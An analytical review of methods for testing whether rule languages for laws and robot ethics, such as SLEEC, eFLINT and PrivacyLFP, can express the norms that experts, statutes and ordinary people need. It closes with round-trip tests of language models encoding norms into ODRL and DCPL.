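LTL can separate lawful from unlawful conduct for these types, so it should get a tick if that is what a row tests. It fails if the row tests for permissions that other rules can refer to, as Governatori's test did. Lawyers have some reason to prefer the second test, because statutes do refer to permissions.

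One can also build the missing concepts into a temporal logic. van Binsbergen, Esterhuyse and Müller (2026), in *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language*, mention Normative Temporal Logic, which takes a logic of branching futures and replaces its operators for "in every future" and "in some future" with operators for obligation and permission. A permission then describes which futures are open, so it no longer has to be a prediction about what will happen. Ordinary deontic logics have the opposite weakness to LTL, since they can state that a permission conflicts with a prohibition but do not represent actions, events or time.

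### Powers and "counts as" rules

The classification has no row for legal powers. A power is the capacity to perform an act that changes what people must or may do, such as signing a purchase agreement, which creates a duty to pay. Having a power differs from having permission to use it. An employee can have the power to bind a company to a contract that the manager has told them not to sign. If the employee signs, the company is bound even though the employee broke a rule.

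Powers often depend on rules about what counts as what. At an auction, for example, raising a hand counts as a bid. Van Binsbergen and colleagues designed eFLINT, a language for rules from laws, contracts and company policies, to represent both powers and counts-as rules. In their auction example, `raise-hand` is a physical action, and a clause called `Syncs with` makes it trigger the institutional action `place-bid`. When the auctioneer closes the bidding, the highest bidder acquires a duty to pay, and the auctioneer can claim the money.

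In SLEEC, rules about what counts as what are left implicit in the names of events. For example, whoever connects the event `ConsentGiven` to the robot's camera has to decide whether a nod counts as consent, and the specification doesn't record that decision. In eFLINT, it would be a rule that a lawyer could read and dispute.

But separating power from permission is difficult even in eFLINT, a language made for it. In current versions, an action takes effect whether or not the rules allow it, as with the disobedient employee. The printed auction rule names the auctioneer as the one who closes the bidding, but it doesn't make the effects depend on who closes it. If a bidder closed the sale, the software would report a violation and still create the debt. To make the bidder's act void, the rule's writer has to add a separate condition to the effects.

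van Binsbergen and colleagues are frank about what eFLINT still lacks:

- It treats a prohibition as nothing more than the absence of permission, so it cannot represent a rule that permits something in conflict with a rule that forbids it.
- It has no explicit way to give one norm priority over another.
- It has no clocks, continuous quantities or probabilities.
- Its interpreters cannot report how a fact came to be true.
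- Lawyers without software expertise would struggle to use it.

The auction rules have no clock, so the buyer breaks the duty to pay when a true-or-false fact called `undue-payment-delay` becomes true, and somebody outside the rules has to decide when that happens. SLEEC can express a deadline such as "within 30 days", but it can't express the rule that closing a sale creates the debt. Which of the two languages counts as more expressive depends on whether the list has more rows about time or about legal relations.

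Much of what other languages leave out follows from their purpose. Catala and RegelSpraak serve tax and benefits law, where most rules calculate an amount, so neither has built-in obligations, permissions or powers. Access-control languages are used to decide whether someone may open a file, which suits permissions and prohibitions. They are less suited to a duty to delete the data after a year, because by then the access is over. The name of a construct can also be misleading. ODRL, a standard for policies on the use of digital media, has a construct called an obligation, but van Binsbergen and colleagues cite research that finds it closer to a permission.

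### What does "partly expressive" mean?

Ali, Sileno and Van Engers (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Assess Languages Proposed for Rules as Code*, include expressivity in a much wider checklist. "Rules as code" is the effort to publish laws in a form that computers can process. They collected criteria from three earlier frameworks and added others, such as support from management, from research on why organisations adopt new technology. They merged these into 15 categories: seven concern the technology, five the organisation and three the outside world. They define expressiveness, one of the technology categories, as the ability to capture a broad range of rule types and domain logic.

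The framework was tried on RegelSpraak, a restricted form of Dutch in which the Dutch Tax Administration writes tax rules. RegelSpraak scored "partly" in six of the 15 categories, including expressiveness. The reason given for the expressiveness score is that RegelSpraak can model both tax rules and general rules, but is less broadly expressive than formal logic languages.

A tax official learns very little from the statement that RegelSpraak is "less expressive than logic", which would be true of nearly any language that ordinary officials can read. The statement compares languages, but the definition concerns types of rule. Ali and colleagues do not say which types RegelSpraak cannot express, or report trying to encode particular rules. The Tax Administration has used the language for years, which suggests that it can express most of what tax officials need. They might not notice the missing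 constructs, but someone writing rules for a care robot would notice them at once.

Ali and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their framework does not yet deal properly with the problem a tool is meant to solve, which is a serious gap for a verdict on expressivity. A mark of "partly" could mean that a language can express some types of norm but not others, that it can express every type with a workaround, or that it can express simple cases but not complex ones. A user would choose differently in each case. A partial mark would be useful if it came with the rule that caused trouble and a description of what the writer had to do about it.

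### Does a checklist predict what experts will want?

In the 2025 SLEEC study, experts reported three obstacles: bans that need a time limit, responses that cannot contain "and", and vague times. These can be roughly compared with the classification of obligations. One could have predicted the first obstacle from the classification, because a ban that lasts until someone consents is a maintenance obligation. The classification does not cover joining two actions or vague language, and its warning about strong permission matches none of the reported complaints.

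A success rate of one in three is poor, though five experts and two systems are too few to be conclusive. Much of what frustrates rule writers is the lack of ordinary grammar, such as the word "and", which doesn't require a theory of obligation.

Lists of requirements drawn from practical use may do better. Van Binsbergen and colleagues drew up 38 requirements from their experience of building and applying eFLINT, including work on 11 software systems. Two of these requirements are support for terms whose meaning the rule writer deliberately leaves open, such as "undue delay", and support for priorities between norms. The first would have pointed to the trouble with "in a few minutes", and the second to the problem with the home-care robot, whose rule writers needed a smoke alarm to override every ban on calling for help. However, the list reflects the needs of people who build data-sharing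 and government systems, and none of its requirements concern distress or embarrassment.

### Longer checks

Designers can keep adding constructs to a rule language until it covers every item on a checklist. One drawback is that the software may then take longer to check the rules, or may never finish.

SLEEC is a small language, but its checks are already slow. Getir Yaman and colleagues took sets of 5, 10, 15 and 21 rules for the dressing robot and made versions of them with every deadline two, four or eight times as long. The software only has to compare pairs of rules that share events or measures, and the sets contained 5, 12, 32 and 49 such pairs. The number of pairs grew almost tenfold while the number of rules grew fourfold, though the researchers describe this as only slightly faster than linear growth. They had also chosen the smaller sets to contain as many related pairs as possible,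 so randomly chosen sets would probably show steeper growth.

| Deadlines | Longest total time for both consistency checks |
|---|---|
| As the experts wrote them | 38 minutes |
| Twice as long | 92 minutes |
| Four times as long | 5.3 hours |
| Eight times as long | 41 minutes, without the largest set |

The last row omits the largest set, whose redundancy check timed out. The other figures are acceptable for work a team does while designing a robot, as the researchers point out, and the team could split the pairs across several computers. But 21 rules is not many, and the server had two terabytes of memory.

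The time for conflict checks grew roughly in proportion to the number of pairs, while the time for redundancy checks grew exponentially. A conflict check looks for dead ends in a single process, but a redundancy check has to compare two processes. Both have to allow for every combination of readings at every clock tick. With *m* true-or-false measures there are 2*ᵐ* combinations, so each new measure in a pair of rules can double the work. Adding exceptions for distress and undress therefore makes the rules more humane but also slower to check.

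Checking a robot's design against the rules is a separate step, and how long it takes depends mostly on the design. The check took 14 seconds for the drone and 863 seconds for the dressing robot.

Mohamed, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Set Constraints with Comprehensions and Bounded Quantifiers*, proved that relaxing one restriction can make a language impossible to check in general. They study a logic of finite sets with a "filter", which picks out the members of a set that meet some condition. If the condition cannot mention sets, and software can already decide questions about individual members, there is a procedure that always stops with the right answer. No such procedure can exist once the condition may mention sets, because the logic can then encode arbitrary polynomial equations in whole numbers, and mathematicians have known since 1970 that no general method can tell which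 of those have solutions.

SLEEC rules can fall outside the safe part of this logic, because "When A then B within 30 seconds" means that for every A there is some B, and the safe part does not cover that combination in general. Software can still do well without a guarantee. Mohamed and colleagues extended cvc5, a general-purpose logic solver, and gave it 1,362 problems from the SLEEC tools with a limit of 20 seconds each. It solved all but 35. Four more conventional encodings left between 875 and 1,215 unsolved, while the SLEEC project's own checker solved all 1,362.

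Troquard and colleagues' proof about combined obligations suggests that the missing "and" would be much easier to add than a rich language for sets.

### More room for error

Developers also have to implement each construct correctly. When Mohamed and colleagues ran the SLEEC problems through cvc5, some answers differed from those of the existing SLEEC checker. The differences exposed a few soundness bugs in the checker's translation of rules into logic, so the checker could give a wrong answer without warning. One bug came from a name clash inside nested "every" and "some" statements. The developers of both tools made several rounds of repairs.

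An ethicist could not have found these bugs by reading the rules, because the rules were correct. Finding them took a second, independent implementation. Small research languages rarely have one, and every new construct adds to the work of building it.

eFLINT does have a second implementation. Its original interpreter mishandles negation in some situations and reaches conclusions that contradict the rules. A newer interpreter translates the rules for Clingo, an established logic solver, which deals with negation properly. It is also faster. On the most complex of four test scenarios from a Dutch data-sharing scheme, with about 1,500 lines of rules, it took 3.7 seconds and the original took 19.5. But the newer interpreter leaves out physical actions, the construct that separates what people can do from what they may do. The company that runs the scheme's software chose the newer one.

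Richer languages are also harder to read correctly. In eFLINT, a rule that counts numbers can give different answers depending on how the writer declared them. If the writer states that 1, 3 and 5 hold, the count is five if the writer declared the range 1 to 5, but three if the writer declared all whole numbers. Van Binsbergen and colleagues warn that this difference can cause errors that are hard to diagnose.

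The language designers' own auction example contains a simpler mistake. In the text, the winning bidder owes 140 for a watch, because the bids start at 100 and rise four times by 10. The printed code sets the increment to 20, so the debt is 180. The designers missed this even though the example is short and the arithmetic is easy to check.

### One language for lawyers and another for programmers

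eFLINT's designers accepted that a language with powers, duties and derived facts would be too difficult for most lawyers. They meant eFLINT for software experts and put it underneath a simpler language called FLINT. A lawyer using FLINT fills in a form for each action in a law, with boxes for who performs it, who is affected, and what it creates or ends. Software turns the form into eFLINT code, and a programmer completes it.

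This arrangement lets the lower language have as many constructs as it needs without showing them to lawyers. But the lawyer then depends on a programmer to finish the rule, and each may leave important choices to the other. For instance, a FLINT form about marriage has boxes for the couple and for the valid marriage that results. The eFLINT code generated from it runs, but it treats "valid marriage" as a single true-or-false fact, so it can record several couples but only one marriage among them. A programmer can fix this by limiting the rules to one couple or by attaching each marriage to its spouses. The right choice depends on whether the software will be used to judge one case or keep a register, and the form doesn't include that information.

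Domain experts at ICTU, an IT organisation within the Dutch government, used an editor that combines the two languages and found it useful for formalising laws, but the split between the languages made it difficult for legal and software experts to work together. Van Binsbergen and colleagues suggest that both groups might work better with shared documents in a single language, and propose hiding constructs such as `Syncs with` behind more familiar wording. For example, a lawyer would write that raising a hand "qualifies as" placing a bid, without needing to know how the software carries that out.

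## What do test rules from existing law and from the public show?

Nobody could calculate coverage for the five SLEEC experts because nobody had listed the rules the experts wanted before they saw the grammar. A researcher can get such a list without inviting experts, either from a statute, whose drafters had never heard of the language under test, or from ordinary people's answers about what they want a machine to do.

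### Two American privacy laws

The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act (GLBA) limits what US banks may do with their customers' personal information, and the HIPAA privacy rule sets similar limits for health records. In *Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, Barth, Datta and colleagues (2006) used linear temporal logic (LTL) to build a language for such rules and reported that it could "capture naturally many notions of privacy" in both laws.

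One GLBA clause shows both the appeal and the weakness of this approach. A bank may not disclose personal information unless it "provides or has provided" a notice to the customer. Zimmer (2007), in *Economist on Contextual Integrity*, quotes a plain rendering of the formula from *The Economist*: if the bank sends the information to a third party, then it previously sent the customer a notice or eventually sends one. This is short and readable, but "eventually" sets no deadline, so a bank that sends the notice thirty years later has complied. A SLEEC response without `within` can likewise be delayed indefinitely.

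Four years later Datta and a new team tried to encode every requirement in the two laws about passing on information. DeYoung, Garg and colleagues (2010), in *Experiences in the Logical Specification of the HIPAA and GLBA Privacy Laws*, count 84 such clauses in HIPAA and 15 in GLBA, against nine in the earlier encodings. The older language could not express them all. Their longer account, *Logical Specification of the GLBA and HIPAA Privacy Laws* (DeYoung, Garg and colleagues, 2010), describes three main gaps:

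- **Purposes.** HIPAA lets a hospital use health information for its own treatment, payment or operations, but the language had no way to state what a disclosure was for.
- **Clock time.** GLBA requires a bank to send each customer a privacy notice at least once a year, and LTL deals only with the order of events.
- **Self-reference.** Under GLBA, a company that receives information from a bank may pass it to another outsider only if the bank could lawfully have disclosed it to that outsider directly. The definition of a lawful disclosure therefore refers to itself.

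The new logic, PrivacyLFP, handles all three. It sorts clauses into norms that permit a disclosure (φ⁺) and norms that restrict it (φ⁻), and defines a lawful disclosure as one that satisfies at least one of the former and all of the latter:

maysend = (φ₁⁺ ∨ φ₂⁺ ∨ …) ∧ (φ₁⁻ ∧ φ₂⁻ ∧ …)

If one of these norms contains maysend, the definition becomes an equation that may have several solutions. Suppose disclosure A is lawful exactly when disclosure B is. The equation holds if both are lawful or if neither is. DeYoung and colleagues take the largest solution, which treats a disclosure as lawful unless the text rules it out.

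Nine clauses had not led the earlier team to add any of these features, which is a reason to distrust small samples picked by a language's designers. PrivacyLFP has a related problem because its designers chose its features after studying the two laws. We would therefore expect it to encode 99 clauses from them, and a third privacy law would have been a fairer test.

The 99 clauses also exclude the sections that were hard to encode. For example, DeYoung and colleagues left out a GLBA section that tells agencies to set standards for keeping customer records secure and confidential, because it doesn't specify what anyone must do. That is reasonable, since nobody has yet turned the norm in such a section into a normative requirement. It is harder to defend leaving out a HIPAA clause about an organisation that knew a recipient of its data was persistently breaking their agreement. This clause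 seems no vaguer than the clauses about beliefs that the team did encode. They left it out because it doesn't regulate a particular transmission, so the logic's subject matter helped to decide which clauses were included.

### What the privacy laws reveal about SLEEC

Of the 84 HIPAA clauses, 58 permit a disclosure, 7 restrict one and 19 are exceptions. HIPAA forbids any disclosure it does not permit. SLEEC has no form for permissions. Its experts did not complain about this, but someone encoding HIPAA would notice almost at once, because they would have to merge the 58 permissions into the conditions of a single ban and edit it whenever the law added a permission.

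GLBA, by contrast, has no explicit permissions, only 5 restrictions and 10 exceptions, so anything it does not forbid is lawful. This structure suits SLEEC better, but GLBA requires a yearly notice until the customer leaves the bank, and SLEEC has no "until".

GLBA also defines a consumer as either the individual or that person's legal representative, which would cause problems in most rule languages. To follow this definition, DeYoung and colleagues had to replace "send" with a broader notion of sending throughout the GLBA formulas, though they could encode every other clause to match the legal text piece by piece. That replacement is the sort of change Felleisen's test picks out, where one short addition forces edits throughout the rule set.

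Encoding a clause did not always mean that software could apply it. HIPAA lets a hospital tell the police about a death if it suspects a crime, and the formula for this includes the name `believes-death-may-be-result-of-crime`. A person has to supply the answer, as with `informationDisclosureNotPermitted` in the dressing robot's rules. DeYoung and colleagues are open about this, and they estimate how much human checking each clause needs for each disclosure:

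| Checking needed | GLBA clauses | HIPAA clauses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 17 |
| A little, by a trained non-expert | 4 | 30 |
| A lot, by a legal or medical expert | 3 | 37 |

The logic can express all 99 clauses, but 40 of them still need an expert each time. The figures also depend on some work being done in advance, such as a lawyer approving one standard privacy notice for all customers. A study of SLEEC could report its results in the same way, to show how much of each rule the language expresses and how much is hidden in its names.

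Encoding the law also exposed a loophole. Suppose a bank gives information to company A, which lawfully passes it to company B. The clause on passing information along covers only companies that received it from a bank, so it does not stop B from giving the information to anyone. DeYoung and colleagues give one formula that reproduces the loophole and another that closes it. They can tell which formula matches the law as written because its wording is fixed and public, whereas the SLEEC study did not keep the experts' original wording.

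### Several coders, one statute

The formulas for HIPAA and GLBA reflect one team's reading. Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding legislation*, tested how much such readings vary. Three legally trained research assistants encoded parts of Australia's Copyright Act in a language based on Defeasible Deontic Logic, which has explicit obligations and permissions and lets one rule override another. Each had up to seven and a half hours a week for two weeks.

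In the first week, the coders encoded four sections about fair dealing, such as copying for research or for parody, without talking to each other. In the second week, they spent two hours agreeing on names for the key statements, then separately encoded three other sections. The researchers measured similarity as the number of names or rules that two coders shared, divided by the average number they had written. They repeated the comparison after standardising tenses, dropping words like "the" and repairing rules that would not run.

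| Average similarity between two coders | First week | Second week |
|---|---|---|
| Names, as written | 4% | 58% |
| Names, after tidying | 40% | 85% |
| Rules, as written | 0% | 1% |
| Rules, after tidying | 17% | 39% |

The rise in shared names is partly automatic, because everyone worked from the same list in the second week. The sections also differed between the weeks, so the meeting may not explain the whole change. The more informative result is that two lawyers encoding the same sections had well under half their rules in common, even with shared names and tidy files.

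These figures probably understate how far the coders agreed about the law, since the program compared text and not meaning. "If A or B, then C" is equivalent to two separate rules, "if A then C" and "if B then C", but the program does not count them as a match. In one case, a coder put an exclusion for computer programs into the condition of a single rule, while another wrote a general rule, an exception and a statement that the exception overrides the rule. Witt and colleagues consider both technically sound. Applying both encodings to the same situations and comparing the verdicts would be more informative.

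Other differences do matter. For the section about research or study, one coder used a single name for both, while another used eight names, separating research from study and lecturing from teaching. With the single name, nobody can later add a rule that treats research differently from study. A test that checked only whether the section had been encoded would pass both versions.

*An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025) describes a more recent experiment, in which two groups of four people were given a fixed procedure for encoding the same seven sections and one more. Coders name the basic statements, identify obligations and permissions, find the if-then structure, and only then write the rules in logic. Five sentence patterns, such as subject-predicate-object, guide the choice of names. The researchers report a significant improvement on the results of Witt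 and colleagues.

Their own examples show that the procedure still leaves coders with choices. "The author was a qualified person" can become either `Author_Was_Qualified_Person` or `Qualified_Person_Author`, depending on which pattern the coder applies. Another example looks like a legal mistake. The Act defines copyright as certain exclusive rights "unless the contrary intention appears", which normally means that the definition does not apply where the Act uses the word differently. The example instead encodes this as a rule that no copyright exists in the work if a contrary intention appears. Coders who copied this rule would agree with one another but encode the Act incorrectly.

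Such mistakes can be costly. Witt and colleagues cite Australia's "robodebt" system, which used automated data-matching to raise welfare debts. The software could express the rules it was given, but those rules contained legal errors that led to hundreds of thousands of wrongful debts and a settlement worth more than 1.8 billion Australian dollars.

It is unclear who should judge whether an encoding is right. Witt and colleagues point out that in Australia only the courts can settle what a statute means. Bartolini, Lenzini and Santos, who formalize the EU's data protection law, note that legal experts need to validate the formulas but are unlikely to know the notation. Stanford's *HIPAA as Logic Program* translates HIPAA into the programming language Prolog one statement at a time and shows the two side by side, which helps a lawyer who can read a little Prolog.

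Coding legal text is also slow. The researchers who ran the 2025 experiment mention reports that a proficient coder codes four or five pages a day and that burnout is common. Cristani, Governatori and colleagues (2025) have set out to measure the time properly.

### Requirements that engineers had already written

Engineers who check software and hardware designs also write down what a system must and must not do. Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett suspected that most of these requirements follow a few patterns, and had already published a set of templates, each with translations into LTL and other notations. For *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification* (1999), they collected 555 specifications from at least 35 sources, including published papers, other researchers and students, and found that 511 (92%) fitted a template.

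The three most common patterns made up about four-fifths of the sample: "response", where one thing must always follow another (245 specifications); "universality", where something holds throughout (119); and "absence", where something never happens (85). SLEEC's `when` and `then` are a form of response, so SLEEC was built around the most common pattern.

The 92% depends on generous marking by the people who designed the templates. They counted 49 specifications as matches even though these needed a new variant of the response pattern, and they added notes to the system afterwards to cover them. Without these the share falls to 83%. About ten specifications were faulty, and the researchers also counted those where the writer's intention was clear and matched a template. This makes sense for a study of what people want to say, but the researchers had to guess the intention.

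Of the 85 specifications of absence, 53 describe a ban that never ends once it has started, and the other 32 describe a ban that ends when some event happens. None is the kind of ban that SLEEC offers, which lasts for a fixed number of seconds or minutes. Engineers evidently have plenty of use for bans that SLEEC leaves out. But the absence of timed bans shows little about what they wanted, because the languages available to them, such as LTL, have no clock.

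Dwyer and colleagues provide some rare evidence on whether seeing a language changes what people ask for. They, their collaborators and their students had written 304 of the specifications, 165 before the templates existed and 139 after. All 139 fitted a template, so the 44 specifications that fitted none were written either before the templates existed or by people working without them. On its own, this suggests that people who know the available forms stop asking for anything else.

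However, the later specifications were also more ambitious. A third of them applied only during part of a system's run, such as between two events, compared with 5% of the earlier ones, and several complex patterns appeared for the first time. People seem to have got ideas from the templates for requirements they had not thought of requesting. The two groups of specifications may also have come from different projects, so the comparison can't establish how much of the difference was due to the templates. *Survey Data*, the online collection, keeps the earlier and later specifications in separate files, so others can compare them.

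Teaching experts the rule language at the start of a test can skew what they ask for. They may leave out wishes that don't fit the language, or write elaborate rules because the grammar has a form for them. The SLEEC experts were free to imagine any future ability, but they had the grammar in front of them as they did so.

### What people want from a smart home

*Programming IoT-spaces* (Soares, Dias and colleagues, 2021) describes a study in which Ur and colleagues (2014) asked 318 online workers to list five things they would want a smart home to do. The researchers then tried to express the answers as trigger-action rules of the form "if this happens, do that", and 62.6% of the answers fitted.

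Not all of the other 37.4% should count against the language. The answers fell into four groups:

- programming, such as turning the lights on automatically when it gets dark
- self-regulation, such as keeping the house at a preferred temperature
- remote control, such as turning on the lights from a phone
- specialised functions, such as a machine that makes breakfast

Some requests from the public, such as a breakfast machine or a phone button that turns on a light, are not rules. A fair coverage figure would leave them out, but someone has to decide which requests count as rules. A researcher who likes the language has an incentive to define rules narrowly, because leaving out requests it can't express raises the figure.

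Ur and colleagues tested usability in a separate study, in which 226 workers tried to build assigned automations with IFTTT, a web service for trigger-action rules. At least 80% succeeded, which shows that most people can write rules that someone else has chosen to suit the tool. The 62.6% figure concerns the rules people wanted. In the SLEEC study, the same five people came up with the rules and wrote them, so its results do not separate expressivity from usability.

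They also examined 67,169 rules that people had shared on IFTTT. These are rules from real users, but they include only what IFTTT can already express. A later study of 320,000 IFTTT rules by other researchers found that most were simple, and suggested that this was both because devices offer only simple controls and because most household tasks are simple. Finished rules can't be used to distinguish between these explanations, because they don't include the complicated rules that people wanted but couldn't write.

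Soares and colleagues wanted a more concrete version of the open question. They gave 20 people the plan of a house with a garden and pool and a list of smart devices, encouraged them to add any others on the market, and asked for as many automations as they liked in any wording. They received 177:

| Type of automation | Number |
|---|---|
| A sensor triggers a device | 103 |
| A device runs on a schedule | 42 |
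| Sensors combined with a period of time | 15 |
| Sensors with timers | 9 |
| Use of an outside service, such as a weather forecast | 5 |
| One-off actions | 2 |
| Devices with timers | 1 |

All 177 fitted one of the seven types, but this is not evidence of expressivity, because the researchers drew up the types from the answers. The boundaries between the types are also unclear, since the paper gives the same description and examples for the two types that combine sensors with time.

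Some answers needed rewriting before any ordinary tool could run them. One participant wanted the "intensity of lights based on the available natural light". Soares and colleagues suggest a rule that brightens the lights by a set amount whenever the room falls below a set level. The participant described a smooth relationship, but the rewritten rule works in steps and can only make the lights brighter. Another answer, to shut down all unnecessary devices, depends on a judgement about what is necessary. Both answers count as valid automations in the study, but nobody asked the participants whether they would accept the rewritten rules.

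The answers also show that people naturally join actions together. One participant wanted the house to sound an alarm, text the owner and call the fire brigade when smoke sets off the detectors. SLEEC would need three rules to express this, because a response cannot contain "and". An older survey by Dey and colleagues, which Soares and colleagues summarise, collected 371 descriptions from 20 people. Nearly a quarter of the rules used explicit "and" or "or", though many of these may have been in the conditions, where SLEEC allows "and".

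### What each source of rules leaves out

| Source | What it samples | Who judges success | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy laws (DeYoung and colleagues) | Enacted clauses about passing on information | The logic's designers | Norms that no legislature has enacted |
| One statute, several coders (Witt and colleagues) | Seven sections of a copyright act | A program that compares text | Mistakes that all the coders share |
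| Existing specifications (Dwyer and colleagues) | Requirements that somebody had mostly formalised already | The templates' designers | Requirements that people gave up on |
| Open wishes (Ur and colleagues) | What online workers want from an imaginary home | The researchers | Whether people would accept the encoded rule |
| Wishes with a house plan (Soares and colleagues) | What 20 people want from listed devices | The researchers | Wishes that the list discouraged |
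| Invited experts (the SLEEC study) | Rules written in the language | The experts and the language's developers | Rules that the experts dropped |

The gap in the first row is serious for machines that do new things. No statute covers what a robot should do when an undressed and distressed person asks it to open the curtains. Legislators also leave most matters of tact and kindness unregulated, so of the five kinds of norm in SLEEC's name, a statute mainly tests the legal one. A language could therefore encode all of HIPAA and still have no good way to express a rule about embarrassment.

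Open wishes have a different weakness, which is that people mention what comes to mind and probably leave out problems they have never had. The lawyers and ethicists in the SLEEC study thought about consent, disclosure and medical emergencies, while the examples from the smart-home surveys are mostly about lights, heating and coffee. A house plan or a list of devices makes answers more specific and easier to compare, but Soares and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may have biased the choice of scenarios. Their most common type of automation was a sensor that triggers a device, which is to be expected from people who had just read a list of sensors and devices.

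### From homes and software to ethics

The percentages from these studies do not apply to ethical and legal norms, because the kinds of rules are too different. A language that can express 92% of engineers' requirements, or 62.6% of household wishes, might express a much larger or smaller share of what an ethicist wants from a care robot.

Exceptions are the clearest difference. They account for 29 of the 99 clauses in the two privacy laws, and the 233 SLEEC rules for nine systems have 111 defeaters. None of the examples that Soares and colleagues print contains an "unless" or forbids the house to do anything. Someone automating their own home is usually the person who benefits, and can switch the system off if it annoys them. Only 6.5% of the rules in the survey by Dey and colleagues mentioned personal relationships, but a care robot has to deal with a user, a daughter, a doctor and a visitor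 who may all want different things.

Approximating a rule also does less harm at home. If the lights come on at slightly the wrong brightness, nobody is much worse off, so a researcher can reasonably count the rewritten rule as a success. Rewriting "do not film me until I consent" as a 30-day ban changes the rule much more.

Software requirements are closer to ethical norms in logical structure, since they include bans, sequences of events and conditions that hold over a period of time. But their terms usually have exact meanings. An engineer can write that a server must eventually register a request without working out what counts as a request, whereas a lawyer encoding HIPAA has to consider what somebody believed and why they sent a message.

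Gaps in a grammar carry over to other domains better than percentages do. If people need to join two actions to deal with a smoke alarm at home, they will need to do so for a care robot too. These sources contain signs of all three obstacles that the SLEEC experts reported. Engineers' specifications include bans that end when an event occurs, and household wishes include joined actions. GLBA is vague about time, because it requires a bank to give customers a chance to object before it discloses their information but does not specify how long they must have to respond. DeYoung and colleagues encoded this delay as an unspecified constant, *c*.

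HIPAA also shows a need for permissions, which the five experts never raised. A developer could have found all four gaps from published material before recruiting anyone. Finding no gaps is much weaker evidence about a language than finding some, because household wishes contain few exceptions and few conflicts between people, which are the hardest parts of a care robot's rules to write.

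## What changes when a language model does the encoding?

In the studies so far, everyone who encoded rules first had to learn a notation. With a language model as the encoder, an expert can state a rule in English without looking at the grammar. Misspelt names and forgotten declarations then no longer count against the language, but when an encoded rule is wrong, the cause is harder to identify.

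Suppose an ethicist says "ask the user before filming them", and a language model encodes this as a rule that lets a care robot film someone who agreed once, a month ago. The ethicist may have meant that the robot should ask every time, but didn't say so. The model may have misinterpreted a clear instruction. Or it may have interpreted the instruction correctly, but written the closest rule it could because the notation has no way to make consent expire. A researcher can't tell which of these happened from the rule alone.

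Researchers also lose a useful signal when a model replaces the SLEEC experts, who noticed and reported when the grammar hindered them. A model can instead write valid code that is only roughly right, without reporting a problem. The number of encoded rules is then very weak evidence that the language is expressive enough, and the test depends almost entirely on checking whether each rule matches the norm it encodes.

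### Modelling fitness

Sileno and Marino, in *Testing Modelling Fitness of Normative Specification Languages for LLMs*, propose a separate name, modelling fitness, for what such a test measures. It means how accessible a notation is to a particular modeller for a particular task. This depends on whether the modeller interprets the scenario correctly and how easily they can use the notation with the concepts they already have. For example, a Java programmer finds Kotlin more familiar than Rust, while a C programmer finds Rust more familiar. Expressive power doesn't explain the difference, because programs in all these languages can do the same jobs.

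A language model's background is its training text. Sileno and Marino therefore expect models to do best with common scenarios, with notations and file formats that appear often in that text, and with notations whose terms correspond directly to concepts. They don't test these hypotheses. If the hypotheses are right, models could do better with a clumsy old language than with a well-designed new one because the web has more examples of the old one. A language's fitness could also rise when a better model comes out, even though its grammar and expressivity haven't changed.

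### The mirroring test

When a notation comes with a reasoning engine, a researcher can have a model encode a scenario and a yes-or-no question, and then see whether the engine gives the right answer. Some notations for norms have no engine, so Sileno and Marino devised a test that does without one:

1. A model translates a scenario from English into the notation.
2. It translates the result back into English.
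3. It translates the new English text into the notation again.

The researchers then compare the two English texts with each other, and the two formal texts with each other.

They tried this on 48 simple scenarios from the research literature, teaching material and websites. Four OpenAI models, all well behind the best models of late 2026, translated the scenarios into ODRL, the standard for policies on digital media, and DCPL, a notation for norms that Sileno helped to design. Both notations store a rule as a set of named fields with values.

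The score for English measures how close the two texts are in meaning, as judged by a small language model. For the formal texts there are four measures, each between 0 and 1:

- (a) how many items in one text have a counterpart in the other
- (b) how far the counterparts have the same fields
- (c) how far shared fields hold the same type of data
- (d) how far they hold exactly the same values

Multiplying all four gives the "deep equality" score. The figures below are averages over the 48 scenarios when the prompt included both a schema (a formal list of the permitted fields) and worked examples.

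| Model | Notation | English | Form (a × b × c) | Values (d) | Deep equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | DCPL | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| | ODRL | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| gpt-4.1 | DCPL | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| | ODRL | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | DCPL | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| | ODRL | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| gpt-oss | DCPL | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
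| | ODRL | 0.58 | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

DCPL preserved the English better with every model, while ODRL produced much more regular formal texts. On deep equality, DCPL scored higher with three models and lower with gpt-4.1-mini, so the ranking of the languages depends on which model does the encoding. Scores for single scenarios varied by roughly 0.3 around these averages, so a gap like 0.50 against 0.49 is meaningless.

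Sileno and Marino also tested two additions to gpt-5-mini's prompt. The next table shows how much each one changed the scores, compared with a prompt that had neither.

| Added to the prompt | DCPL: English | DCPL: deep equality | ODRL: English | ODRL: deep equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schema | −0.04 | +0.30 | −0.20 | +0.41 |
| Examples | +0.05 | −0.30 | −0.01 | +0.18 |
| Both | +0.05 | +0.23 | −0.06 | +0.32 |

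They conclude that there is a trade-off between formal consistency and preserved meaning, because the prompt that scored best on deep equality scored worst on English. The ODRL results fit this conclusion well. A schema probably makes the model put every rule into the same few categories and lose whatever doesn't fit them. For DCPL the trade-off looks avoidable, because with both additions the English score was as high as with examples alone, and most of the gain in deep equality remained.

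### Can an empty notation pass?

A notation with a single field called "rule", into which the model copies the English sentence, would get a perfect score on the mirroring test without formalising anything. Encoding the sentence *x* gives {rule: *x*}, and decoding that gives *x* back, so the English texts match exactly, and so do the formal ones.

Any notation whose fields accept free text can partly achieve this. ODRL's scores are compatible with this. Its form is almost perfect, but only a third to a half of its values match, as one would expect if a model filled the same few fields with differently worded phrases each time. But short labels could produce the same pattern, because the fourth measure treats "patient" and "the patient" as different. Sileno and Marino don't report what the fields contained, but anyone could check the output they published.

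A notation without free text has a similar problem with names. A model can write a sensible English sentence from `informationDisclosureNotPermitted` because the name is in English, so the round trip would succeed even if the name had no definition. Replacing the names with neutral letters before the second step would show how much of the norm the formal structure captures on its own.

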